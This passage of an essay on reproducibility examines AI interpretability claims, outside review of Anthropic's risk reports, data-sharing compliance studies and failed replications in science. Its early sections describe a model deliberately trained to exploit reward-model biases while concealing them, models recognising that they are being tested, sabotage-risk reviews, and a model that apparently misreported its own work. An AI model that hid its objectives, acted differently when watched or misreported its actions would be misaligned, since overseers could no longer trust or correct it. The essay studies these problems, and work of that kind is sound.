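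Anthropic had found that deleting true claims from an explanation harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld argue that this doesn't answer the objection, because those claims were all about the input text, not the model's reasoning. Deleting false claims related to the topic also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. One would expect this if the score rewards closeness to the right activation and true claims simply tend to be closer.

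They accept that Anthropic supported its case studies with other methods, but they think the checks on evaluation awareness are not enough. A state that represents artificial prompts or benchmark formatting could respond to the same changes as a belief about being tested. The steering test weakens the formatting explanation because the prompts stayed the same, but its weakness is that it adds a vector the NLA can read directly.

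Anthropic advises treating explanations as hypotheses and checking them. This worked for the language switching because the faulty data could be found. For a hidden goal in a commercial model, there may be no comparable evidence to check against. Šekrst and Geld propose testing a sample of explanations by intervention and separating the words that identify a state from those that describe its role. They would also report the rate of false claims about the text as a minimum error rate for claims that nobody can check.

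### A model with a planted objective

Researchers can give an audit a known answer by planting a goal in the model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created an auditing game in which teams had to discover the hidden goal of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The goal was to please the reward model, the system that scores answers during training.

Anthropic instilled the aim by first training the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal what it was doing. To win, an investigator must discover that the model knows about the biases and exploits them, not just notice that it adds chocolate to recipes.

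In earlier versions of the game, success depended on access to the training data. AI agents could also win with an SAE trained on that data, but not with one trained on text that left out the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an agent an NLA trained only on generic text. The agent found the hidden aim in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for agents without an NLA, even those with other interpretability tools. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, they often found the invented study directly, and the NLA didn't help further.

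Three details make the result less convincing as a model for real audits. The team put the NLA just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located features for reward-model bias. An NLA two-thirds of the way through, the depth used for Opus 4.6, mentioned individual biases but not the aim behind them. An auditor who did not already know the answer would not know which layer to choose. The team also revised the grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model because they considered the old rules unfair to it, but the change could still favour the NLA. The NLA also began as a copy of the altered model, so the verbalizer might have drawn on its own knowledge of the invented study rather than on the activation.

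Outsiders can investigate all three on an open model. According to *Research*, a researcher's online list of publications, an open-source replication in December 2025 rebuilt the altered model using Llama 3.3 70B. With Anthropic's code, outsiders could train NLAs for it at several layers and compare agents with and without them under fixed grading rules. They could also give the verbalizer activations from the ordinary Llama, which was not trained on the invented study. If the explanations still mentioned reward-model bias, the verbalizer would probably be the source. Reinforcement learning for one such NLA might take about 1,500 H100-hours, if compute grows in proportion to model size.

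Such a study would test whether NLAs can reveal a known hidden aim, the general claim behind Anthropic's use of them. It would not show what Opus 4.6 believed during its tests or why Mythos Preview declared it had used no macros.

### Private review by METR

Instead of publishing such evidence, Anthropic shows it to outside reviewers in confidence. Its main reviewer has been METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users, and that evaluators with deep access can instead share evidence and conclusions with the public.

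In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage work or systems. The report's argument relied partly on interpretability. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The public version omitted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR judged that releasing them would not have helped the public much, although Anthropic could have published some information from one passage with little downside.

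METR agreed that Anthropic's assessment, including its interpretability work, had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. METR drew on its own tests of the model's abilities and on cases of cheating it had observed. It read about the interpretability work and judged the argument built on it, but did not test the findings. Its review describes no rerun of any interpretability analysis, and the private materials it lists include no activations or interpretability tools.

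Its main objection was that Opus 4.6 might have recognised the tests, and it recommended investigating this further. The NLA measurements that Anthropic published two months later address this concern, but they too come only from Anthropic.

Private access revealed problems that readers of the public report could not have found. Anthropic told METR that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological flaws, and that an automated scan for training tasks that reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from spring 2026, corrected Anthropic's claim that none of 16 surveyed employees thought Opus 4.6 met a certain capability threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report.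 The review did not involve interpretability.

In both reviews, Anthropic could redact confidential information or veto publication. METR reworded one minor point in the first to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor, and Anthropic made no redactions to the second. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under similar terms in October. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, so it was not an independent test of the interpretability evidence either.

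METR later had much more access. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They were studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so this work did not test the NLA findings.

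Readers may have to take a lot on trust even after a thorough review. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors. METR could state its overall conclusions, disclose which of them depended on redacted material, and disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

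A reviewer with access to the tools, such as METR, could test the NLA findings itself. It could choose new transcripts, run Anthropic's NLA on them, and test a sample of the explanations by steering the model. It could then publish the success rates and scoring rules without releasing Claude's weights or any private conversations.

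## Availability statements and what authors send when asked

METR saw unpublished material because Anthropic shared it in confidence. Most outsiders who need a missing dataset or piece of code can only ask the authors for it. Many journals require an availability statement, in which authors state whether and how others can get their data or code. They often offer the data "on reasonable request". Researchers in several fields have measured how often authors keep that promise, and how often other people can reproduce the results from what the authors send.

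### From 3,556 articles to 118 usable datasets

Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, tested offers to share data on request in all the articles that BioMed Central's 333 journals published in January 2019. About two years after publication, they emailed the corresponding author of each article with such an offer, including offers that mentioned restrictions or a third party's permission. They sent one reminder and signed confidentiality agreements when asked. Gabelica's doctoral thesis, *Data sharing practices among authors of biomedical publications* (2021), gives the number left at each step.

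| Step | Number | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Articles collected | 3,556 | |
| Research articles with an availability statement | 3,416 | 96.1% |
| Statement offered data on request | 1,792 | 52.5% |
| Author replied | 254 | 14.2% |
| Author sent data | 123 | 48.4% |
| Data in a usable format | 118 | 95.9% |

Only 6.6% of the 1,792 offers led to data that someone could reanalyse. Most authors (1,461) did not reply, and another 77 emails bounced.

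Among the authors who replied without sending data, 23 asked for more information about the study and then stopped answering. Fourteen said that their patients had not consented to sharing or that an ethics committee prohibited it. Twelve no longer had access to the data, 11 refused without a specific explanation, and 10 stopped replying after receiving the signed agreement they had requested. Two wanted payment, and one asked what advantage they would get from sharing.

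The team sent its emails from a personal account and did not plan to reanalyze the data, which may have lowered the response rate. One author declined to prepare files for a team that was not interested in the data itself.

### Requests with a specific purpose

Researchers who request data for a particular analysis seem to do better, but they still can't rely on getting it. *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* describes requests sent to neuroimaging researchers for a series of meta-analyses. Of these, 52% got a reply and 29% produced something relevant. Authors were more likely to reply to someone they knew personally. Personal contact also helped some of the groups that rebuilt circuit tracing.

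Authors may not share their data even when their availability statement is detailed. In *Promised Data Unavailable?*, Nuijten describes trying to verify a surprising result from a 2023 trial of mindfulness therapy. The trial's statement named a university repository, set a 12-month embargo and allowed use "for any purpose". After the embargo ended, Nuijten's team emailed the authors repeatedly for nine months without a reply. The journal, *JAMA Psychiatry*, answered that it encourages but does not require data sharing, and that it could not make the authors approve the request.

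It is unclear whether authors who include a data-sharing statement are more likely to send data when asked. Gabelica's thesis also covers 619 anaesthesiology trials, of which only 24 had a statement. Requests produced data for one of those 24 (4.2%) and for 23 of the other 595 (3.9%). *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing* (Hamilton, Hong and colleagues, 2023) combined 105 studies of medical research and found a weak link between statements and sharing. Requests to authors who had offered data on request succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the study. For authors with no statement, the range was 0% to 30%, and authors who had declared their data unavailable never sent any. Statements may therefore be linked to sharing on average, but a reader could not use one to predict the outcome of a given request.

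### Whether the materials reproduce the result

Data that arrive may still be incomplete, and code may not run. In *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility* (2018), Stodden and colleagues tested whether they could get the data and code for 204 randomly chosen *Science* papers, and whether what they got was usable. Since February 2011, the journal had required authors to provide data and code to readers who asked. According to *Replicability or reproducibility?*, 24 of the papers already linked to their materials, and the team emailed authors to request materials for the other 180. They received materials for 36% of those, bringing the total to 44% of the sample. Zimmer recounts in *How to Fix Science's Code Problem* that some authors refused outright to give their code to a stranger, although the journal's policy required it.

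Under a policy of sharing on request, the team had materials for 44% of the papers in the sample. They estimated that they could reproduce the findings of 26% of the sample, or about 59% of the papers with materials. Similar requests to authors in the *Journal of Computational Physics* produced data and code half as often as the emails to *Science* authors (18% against 36%), according to slides from the National Academies.

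In a larger study, reproduction rates varied widely with what the authors released. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* summarises the study, which examined 600 social-science papers from 2009 to 2018. When analysts had both the data and the code, they reproduced 77% of papers exactly and 91% at least approximately. When they had to rebuild the dataset from its original source, such as census records, by following the authors' description, they reproduced only about 11% exactly.

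Outsiders who repeat an interpretability study are usually in a similar position, as Hollowell was with Anthropic's emotion stories, or a worse one, as with Gemma Scope's private training text. But a rebuilt dataset shouldn't be expected to give exactly the same numbers, and a small difference may not change the conclusion. The 11% therefore measures how much detail written descriptions leave out, not how many findings were wrong.

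Access to data can also change a conclusion. Martin-Rodriguez, Fernandez-Gonzalo and Moher (2026), in *The data transparency crisis in research*, cite a review of 37 published reanalyses of shared clinical-trial data. In 13 of them, the interpretation differed from the original paper's.

### Promises compared with mandatory deposit

Some journals require authors to deposit their data publicly when they publish. Hamilton and colleagues estimated how often data were available under each type of journal policy.

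| Journal policy | Authors declared public data | Others could get the data (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 4% (0% to 95%) |
| Encourages sharing | 17% | 8% (0% to 48%) |
| Requires sharing on request | Not estimated | 21% of requests (4% to 47%) |
| Requires public deposit | 65% | 33% (5% to 69%) |

On these figures, the rate under mandatory deposit was 12 percentage points higher than under a duty to share on request, and about four times the rate under encouragement. But each estimate in the last column comes from only two or three studies, the intervals overlap heavily, and Hamilton and colleagues could not compare the policies directly. Among individual journals with a mandate, the rate ranged from 0% to 100%.

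*Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility* gives clearer evidence by comparing articles in the journal *Cognition* from before and after it made open data mandatory. Before the policy, 104 of 417 articles included a statement that their data were available, and 23 of those had data that looked reusable. Afterwards, 136 of 174 articles included one, and 85 had data that looked reusable. The share of all articles with apparently reusable data rose from 5.5% to 49%.

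The researchers then tried to recalculate the main numbers in 35 of the articles with reusable data. They matched every number in 22, but needed the authors' help for 11 of those. In the other 13, at least one number still didn't match after the authors had helped, though none of the mismatches clearly threatened a conclusion. The deposited data were accessible for all 35 articles, but for 24 of them the written account wasn't enough to reproduce the main numbers.

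Data-sharing mandates achieve much less when nobody enforces them. FHI 360's *Is the evidence we use in international development verifiable?* reports that authors refused to provide data and code for 59 of 109 articles. These included 24 of 34 articles in *PLOS ONE* and 10 of 20 in the *Journal of Development Economics*, both of which required authors to provide such files. In surgery, a new policy from an international committee of medical editors had no visible effect on access. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* found that data were available for 2 of 65 trials before the policy and 2 of 65 after it. More of the later trials had a data-sharing statement, and five of these offered data on request, but none of the five teams answered the researchers.

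Economics and political science have gone furthest with enforcement. Several of their leading journals employ a data editor, who checks that the files are complete and reruns the analysis before publication. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) tested 110 articles from 12 journals that require sharing, most of which have a data editor, and reproduced the published results about 85% of the time. The sample favoured studies with public data, so the paper describes this rate as a possible upper bound. Between 2014 and 2021, the share of articles in these journals with a package of data and code rose from 59% to almost 90%. At journals that appointed a data editor, much of the increase came within a year of the appointment.

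Most journals do much less. In *Researcher Adherence to Journal Data Sharing Policies*, Tan, Lin and colleagues looked at more than 12,000 studies published in 2022 in 134 leading medical journals, all of which required or recommended data sharing. Researchers intended to share data in 55% of the studies that tested an intervention and 44% of the observational ones. Most of those who did planned to release only the data behind the published results, and only if the lead investigator approved. Intending to share was more common in journals that required it. In *From policy to practice*, Ivimey-Cook, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues (2025) found that 38% of 275 ecology and evolution journals mandated data sharing and 27% mandated code sharing. One of them, *Proceedings of the Royal Society B*, returns submissions that leave out the data.

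Moher, who co-wrote the 2026 paper on the data transparency crisis, wants journals to stop accepting offers to share data on request. He argues in Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* (2026) that journals should confirm access to the data before they accept an article. *PLOS Medicine* had already extended its sharing requirements from data to code in May 2026, as Lumbard, Cadwallader and Soper (2026) explain in *Requiring code sharing to strengthen transparency and trust in research*.

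### Code from AI researchers

AI researchers share code far more often than medical researchers, for whom Hamilton and colleagues put the rate below 0.5%. Code sharing became common in AI only fairly recently. *Replicability or reproducibility?* cites a survey in which only 6% of 400 algorithms presented at two leading AI conferences came with code. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* reports that NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, later raised code sharing from below 50% to nearly 75% in one year.

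However, released code often fails to run. The same article cites a study in which less than half the code ran, even after the researchers had contacted its authors. In ecology, *Functional R code is rare in species distribution and abundance papers* found that 28% of papers shared both data and code, and that the code ran successfully in 27% of those, or 7% of all papers.

None of these studies covered interpretability or measured how AI companies respond to requests, so the 7% success rate among biomedical authors cannot be used to estimate how often Anthropic or Google would agree.

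### How far the evidence applies to AI companies

Patient privacy matters less for interpretability research, and a company is less likely than a university team to lose its files. These differences should help, but probably only a little. In the BioMed Central study, 31 authors cited consent, ethics rules, privacy or data they could no longer reach. If all 31 had sent their data, the share of authors who sent data would have risen only from 6.9% to 8.6%. The effect could be larger, because some authors who didn't reply may have had the same reasons. But privacy seems to be only part of the problem. In the studies that allowed a comparison, Hamilton and colleagues found publicly available data for just 35 of 812 medical articles that did not involve human participants.

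Trade secrecy is likely to matter much more. *Data sharing statements* contacted 419 clinical authors who had offered data on request, and 75 set conditions or refused. Nineteen of the 75, about a quarter, cited proprietary data or intellectual property. For an AI company, the model is the product, and some requests would also raise security concerns. Anthropic gave both kinds of reasons for withholding passages from its sabotage report.

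Commercial involvement does not always reduce sharing. In Gabelica's anaesthesiology sample, authors shared data from 4 of 80 commercially funded trials (5.0%) and 20 of 439 trials with non-profit funding (4.6%). Tan and colleagues found that plans to share data were more common in treatment studies if industry was involved. But drug companies publish their trials in journals that ask for a data-sharing statement, and no similar rule applies to a company that publishes interpretability results on its own site.

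Legal review could delay or block requests to AI companies. Staff might need approval from several departments, even if the researchers were willing to share. The nearest comparison in Gabelica's thesis is the 22 authors who asked for a confidentiality or data-transfer agreement. Eight of them (36%) eventually sent data, compared with about half of the other authors who replied.

The size of the request should also matter. Telling Paulo and Belrose about the shared seed in the first Gemma Scope took Google DeepMind almost no effort, yet the answer changed how outsiders interpreted earlier results. A request for the steering strengths missing from Anthropic's rhyme experiments would be similarly small, unlike a request for Claude's activations.

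The journals with the best record can refuse to publish a paper until an editor has checked its files. No outside editor can hold back a finding that a company publishes on its own website, so outsiders depend on what the company chooses to release with it.

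## Failed replications where the written method was incomplete

Others can check an analysis using its data and code, but to repeat an experiment they also need to know exactly what the researchers did. A large project in cancer biology measured how much of this information published papers leave out. Two drug companies, Bayer and Amgen, had reported confirming only about 25% and 11% of the promising findings they tested. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) notes that the companies released very little about the failures because of commercial concerns. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the problem lay in the original findings or in the attempts to repeat them.

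From 2013 to 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology did similar work in public. Its team chose 193 experiments from 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012. Experts reviewed the plan for each experiment before laboratory work began, and the journal *eLife* invited the original authors to join the review. The team described the obstacles in one paper and the outcomes in another.

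### Obstacles to repeating 193 experiments

*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that none of the 193 experiments it examined had a published description complete enough to repeat it. Only 17 needed few clarifications, while 99 needed moderate, strong or extreme ones. Even a paper in the group needing the fewest clarifications left out catalogue numbers, cell density and some instrument settings. A paper in the group needing the most did not give the number of cells injected into the mice or the exact days of measurement.

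The team sent the authors draft protocols with questions. Authors were very or extremely helpful for 79 experiments (41%), but for 61 (32%) they gave no help or never replied. They were only slightly less helpful when the team needed more clarification (a correlation of −0.20). Some replies added no information, such as one saying that the laboratory had used "a standard procedure".

The team needed data from the original experiments to work out how many animals or samples would make a fair test, but at least some of the data were open for just four experiments. On request, authors sent raw data for 31 more and summary figures for 27. Together, these made up 31% of the experiments without open data, well above the 7% of BioMed Central authors who sent data when asked. For 53 experiments, the paper showed only a representative image or graph, so the team sometimes had to estimate the effect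 from it.

| Stage | Experiments | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 193 | 53 |
| Plan submitted for review | 97 | 32 |
| Plan accepted | 87 | 29 |
| Started in the laboratory | 76 | 29 |
| Completed | 50 | 23 |

Of the 76 experiments that started, 51 needed changes to the agreed plan, and the team managed to make all the necessary changes in only 21 of those. In one experiment, tumour cells were supposed to glow so that the team could follow their growth in mice, but no glow appeared. The team fixed this by selecting brighter cells and adjusting the timing. In another, at least 80% of the cancer cells had to take up an inserted gene before the main test could begin. The team tried new cells, new DNA and the original authors' suggestions but never reached 80%, so it stopped, and the paper's claim remains untested.

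A completed replication took 197 weeks on average, and the final cost was about $53,000 per experiment. Even when authors had agreed to share material, the team could not always get it. The team waited more than a year for a legal agreement covering one piece of DNA, then gave up and made the DNA from scratch.

### Outcomes of the 50 completed experiments

The 50 completed experiments covered 158 effects, because one experiment might measure both the size of a tumour and the survival of the mice. In the original papers, 136 of these were positive effects and 22 were null, meaning that the authors had found no meaningful difference. To compare sizes, Errington and colleagues used the standardised mean difference

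$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

where $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the averages of the two groups and $s$ is the standard deviation within them. For the 97 positive effects that allowed this comparison, the median was 2.96 in the original papers and 0.43 in the replications, a fall of 85%.

The share of replications that succeeded depends on how success is defined. The team used seven definitions, two of which make sense only for positive effects. The table covers effects that the original papers reported as numbers.

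| Criterion for success | Positive effects | Null effects |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction as the original | 80 of 101 (79%) | |
| Statistically significant in the same direction (for null effects, not significant) | 42 of 97 (43%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Original effect inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 17 of 97 (18%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Replication's effect inside the original's 95% confidence interval | 42 of 97 (43%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
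| Replication's effect inside the 95% prediction interval | 56 of 97 (58%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Both sets of data combined give the original conclusion | 60 of 97 (62%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Effect at least as large as the original | 3 of 97 (3%) | |

Replications would match the original direction half the time by chance, so 79% is less impressive than it looks. If the original estimates had been accurate, about 87% of the replications should have reached significance, and about half should have found an effect at least as large as the original.

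One replication can pass some tests and fail others. Suppose, as an invented example, that an original experiment found an effect of 3.0, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 5.5, and a larger replication found 1.0, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.8. The replication's effect is a third of the size, yet it passes four tests: it is significant, it lies inside both the original's confidence interval and its slightly wider prediction interval, and it gives a significant result when combined with the original. It fails the fifth test because 3.0 lies outside the replication's confidence interval. Small, imprecise originals are hard to contradict with the lenient tests, and the real originals here had a median sample of about 8, against 12 in the replications.

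Of the positive effects, 40% passed at least three of the five criteria that suit both positive and null effects, compared with 80% of the null effects. The combined rate was 46%. Rodgers and Collings (2021), two editors at *eLife*, conclude in *What have we learned?* that preclinical cancer research is less reproducible than it should be.

The two papers do not show that missing details caused the poor results. The outcomes paper covers only the experiments the team finished, and nobody knows whether these were more or less likely to succeed than the rest. The original studies also had weaknesses that better instructions would not fix. In the 15 animal experiments, none of the original papers reported blinding, which keeps researchers from knowing which animals were treated, and only one reported assigning animals at random. Researchers who know which animals they treated can unintentionally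 inflate an effect, and journals' preference for striking results can inflate published effects further.

### The case that replicators lacked the skill

Mina Bissell, a breast cancer researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had objected to this kind of project before any of its results appeared. In *The risks of the replication drive* (2013), she wrote that new members of her laboratory often needed months, and sometimes a year, to repeat the lab's earlier experiments, even when the original authors worked nearby. An outside team with less time could easily fail, and its report might damage a careful scientist's reputation and end a promising line of research.

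Bissell also argued that the materials change. Cells in culture keep acquiring genetic changes, so two laboratories can buy the "same" cell line and receive different cells. Collaborators at the biotechnology company Genentech, who had worked in her laboratory and knew her methods well, could not reproduce the structure of her cell colonies. When the two groups exchanged materials, they traced the problem to cells from an outside cell bank. She advised replicators to consult the original authors and, if that failed, to repeat the experiment side by side with them.

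Some evidence supports her. In a study that Olena describes in *Potential Causes of Irreproducibility Revealed*, five groups shared protocols, reagents and cell lines and still got different results when they treated cells with cancer drugs. The first results of the cancer project, published in 2017, included a failure to reproduce a finding by Erkki Ruoslahti. He answered that at least a dozen other laboratories had succeeded, according to the trade publication PharmTech. His paper concerned a peptide that helps drugs enter tumours, and it had no detailed protocol for growing the tumours in mice, so the team used the replicating laboratory's standard approach. This substitute may or may not have caused the failure.

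Errington and colleagues, however, found no consistent link between a replication's success and whether the original authors shared materials, how well they answered the team's questions, or what type of laboratory did the work. If skill and materials were the main problem, replications with more help from the original authors should have done better. This is a fairly weak test, since it uses 97 effects from 19 papers and the factors overlapped. Errington and colleagues also cite work in psychology, where critics had blamed poor protocols for earlier failures. Another team repeated those studies with protocols that experts and the original authors had reviewed, and the results did not improve. According to Science News, Errington accepts that technical problems may have hampered some of the cancer replications.

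### A year spent on one step

The best-known example of a missing detail came later from Bissell's laboratory. Hines, Bissell and colleagues described it in *Cell Reports* in 2014. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Reproducible Research* (2014) recounts that Bissell's group in Berkeley and a group in Boston were both breaking breast tissue into single cells and sorting these by type with a machine that detects fluorescent markers. They used the same tissue and protocol but could not get their results to agree.

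The two groups spent about a year checking the procedure step by step before they found the cause, a difference in how they agitated the tissue while it broke down into cells. The Scholarly Kitchen describes the difference as stirring speed, while a short summary in American Laboratory's *NAS Calls it Replicability; We Call it Method Transfer* describes it as stirring versus shaking. Nobody had hidden this step or thought it important, and it was in one of the most routine parts of the work, so the groups had checked the more difficult parts first.

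In the comments below The Scholarly Kitchen's article, a researcher on the cancer project argued that an outside laboratory would have found the difference at once by comparing protocols. Another reader replied that the two groups had found it only by doing the experiment side by side, because written protocols contain limited detail. The researcher made a better point about results that depend on who does the experiment. If a type of cell exists, several techniques should be able to detect it, and one of them might have settled the matter sooner.

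### Building a laser from published instructions

The sociologist Harry Collins had studied such unwritten know-how in physics forty years earlier. In 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser, which ran on carbon dioxide at a much higher pressure than earlier gas lasers. It was hard to pass electricity evenly through the dense gas because the current tended to jump across in a single spark. The equipment was fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

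Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the skill of building a TEA laser reached seven British laboratories. He found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and exchanges of staff, and only from people who had made a laser work. Two attempts to learn failed when the person consulted "had all the particulars" but had never built the device. One group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

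Scientists kept some of the missing information secret. One at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contained enough to prove a success but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who did not know what to ask did not learn it. Collins attributed much of this to competition. The British laboratory that shared most freely was also the furthest ahead and had the least to lose.

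Other details were missing because the inventors did not know that they mattered. One of them learned only through experience that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which nobody had thought significant. Instructions could also make a detail seem more important than it was. Those for one model used equations to specify the shape of the electrodes, which made it seem that the shape had to be very precise. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make, and Collins estimated that it lost perhaps six months and £2,000 as a result. Meanwhile, another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly by hand, and an American group built one with pieces of aluminium banister rail.

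Collins called this kind of knowledge tacit and argued that some of it may be impossible to write down even in principle, much as a list of rules cannot teach someone a language. Fuller instructions still help. When an American laboratory set out to build a laser from a later article that included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, it first telephoned the authors to ask whether the measurements were right. Collins also chose a case that favoured his argument, since the device was new and few people had learned the craft during their training.

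### The experimenter's regress

The builder of a TEA laser can tell whether it works, because it either produces a beam or does not. Many experiments have no such test. In his later book *Changing Order*, Collins compares the laser with the search for gravitational waves. Around 1970, the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them, but others built detectors that found nothing. Physicists could not tell whether those detectors worked without knowing whether there were waves to detect, and they could not know that without a working detector. Collins named this circle the experimenter's regress.

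Some simple arithmetic shows why it matters. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is true before anyone repeats the experiment, and $g$ the probability that the repeat is a good copy. Suppose that a good copy always succeeds if the claim is true, and that every other repeat fails. After a failure, the probability that the claim is true becomes

$$\frac{p\,(1-g)}{1-p\,g}$$

If a finding starts with a 50% probability of being true, a failed replication lowers that to 9% if the copy of the method was 90% likely to be good, and to 41% if it was 30% likely to be good. People who disagree only about the quality of the copy can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same failure. In the experimenter's regress, the failure is also the main evidence about the quality of the copy.

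Something like this happened in the cancer project, when one replication tested whether a type of bone cancer was sensitive to a certain class of drugs. The team could not get all the original cell lines, and the reviewers of its plan did not object to substitutes from the same disease. When the replication found no significant effect, reviewers blamed the substitutes and asked the team to label the result "inconclusive". Errington and colleagues refused because the explanation was a guess that still needed testing. Their practice of reviewing plans in advance makes people take a position on $g$ before they know the result, though it does not remove the regress.

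Collins concluded that a community's agreement settles what counts as a competent experiment, which is a more radical view than most scientists would accept. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, sees a tension between this view and the idea of tacit knowledge, which assumes a real skill that some people have and others lack. If agreement among scientists decides who is competent, it is harder to say what the others are missing. The practical problem remains on either view, but researchers can often reduce it by testing the copy on something other than the disputed effect. The rule that 80% of the cells must take up the gene was a check of this kind. When the cells failed to meet it, the team knew that the experiment could not test the claim.

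### Exact copies and unwritten choices in software

Much of this trouble comes from physical materials, such as cell lines that drift, which software does not have. The National Academies expect two runs of the same computation to agree to the last bit, but do not expect identical results from two studies that each collect new data. An interpretability team that releases the model, the text, the code and the random seeds has therefore passed on its whole method, including the settings that nobody knew were important. A laser builder, by contrast, had to know to look for the transformer's inductance.

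A retrained tool may differ from the original even if the code is identical, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding.

When a company withholds its code, its written method leaves gaps like those in the cancer papers. Unlike a laser builder's skill, details such as the eight settings behind Jeong's mismatched emotion maps are easy to write down or release as a file, so they are missing only because somebody left them out.

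Code does not usually record why a team chose its design, so rerunning it does not show how many variants the team tried and dropped. If a team tries 20 independent settings, each with a 5% chance of producing a spurious result, the chance of at least one spurious result is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Readers who see only the successful setting cannot adjust for this. Researchers may not remember every variant they tried. They also read texts to decide on a feature's label, which takes judgement that is hard to put into rules.

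Outsiders who have to use a stand-in model face the laser builders' problem in full. They can no longer copy the method exactly, so they have to know which details to keep, which to adjust and which do not matter. The null result on introspection in Llama was ambiguous for this reason, since the depth that suited Claude was a poor choice for Llama.

Companies could make such failures easier to interpret without releasing a closed model. Anthropic, for example, could run its private injection software on one open model and publish the settings and success rates. Outsiders could then try to match those rates with their own code before testing other models. If they succeeded but then found nothing in a second model, a faulty reimplementation would be a much less likely explanation.

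## Two industrial AI papers published without their code

Journals can refuse a paper if its authors withhold their code, but the editors of *Nature* made exceptions for two prominent AI results from Google and its sister companies. In January 2020 they published a breast screening model from Google Health, and in May 2024 AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of biological molecules, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs. Outsiders rebuilt AlphaFold 3 within months. The best later evidence on the screening model comes from two studies of an updated version, both co-authored by Google staff.

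### What Google Health reported and withheld

McKinney and colleagues tested their model on mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK and 3,097 in the US. Compared with the original radiologists' decisions, it reduced the rate of false alarms by 1.2 percentage points in the UK and 5.7 in the US, and the rate of missed cancers by 2.7 points in the UK and 9.4 in the US. Two people read every mammogram in the UK, and in a simulation the model cut the second reader's work by 88% without making the overall results meaningfully worse.

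The team released neither the trained model nor the code for training it. They said the code relied too heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware to release, and that their written methods were detailed enough for others to repeat the work with public software.

That October, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues disputed this in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (2020). The model combined three networks, which assessed single lesions, whole breasts and whole cases. The critics looked for six basic training settings for each network.

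| Network | Learning rate | Schedule for changing it | Optimiser | Momentum | Batch size | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Not given | Not given | Gradient descent with momentum | Not given | 4 | Not given |
| Breast | 0.0001 | Given | Adam | Does not apply | Unclear | 120,000 |
| Case | Not given | Not given | Not given | Does not apply | 2 | Not given |

Of the 16 entries that apply, eight were missing and one was unclear. The paper reported 120,000 epochs, but an epoch is one pass through the training data, so that figure is implausibly high and is probably the number of training steps. The paper also left out the settings for augmentation (random changes to training images), which can considerably affect a model's performance.

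Haibe-Kains and colleagues suggested several ways Google could share more without publishing patients' images. It could release the code, even if outsiders couldn't run it unmodified, and show how it worked on a small public dataset. It could publish the model's predictions alongside the true diagnoses so that others could recalculate the statistics. If the images had to stay private, a few independent investigators could check the analysis under controlled access. They argued that without such steps, the paper amounted to "a promotion of a closed technology".

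### Google's reasons

McKinney and six Google colleagues replied in the same issue. They agreed that they had omitted some settings and supplied them in an addendum, along with more detail on augmentation. The added information would fit on a page and came more than nine months after the original paper.

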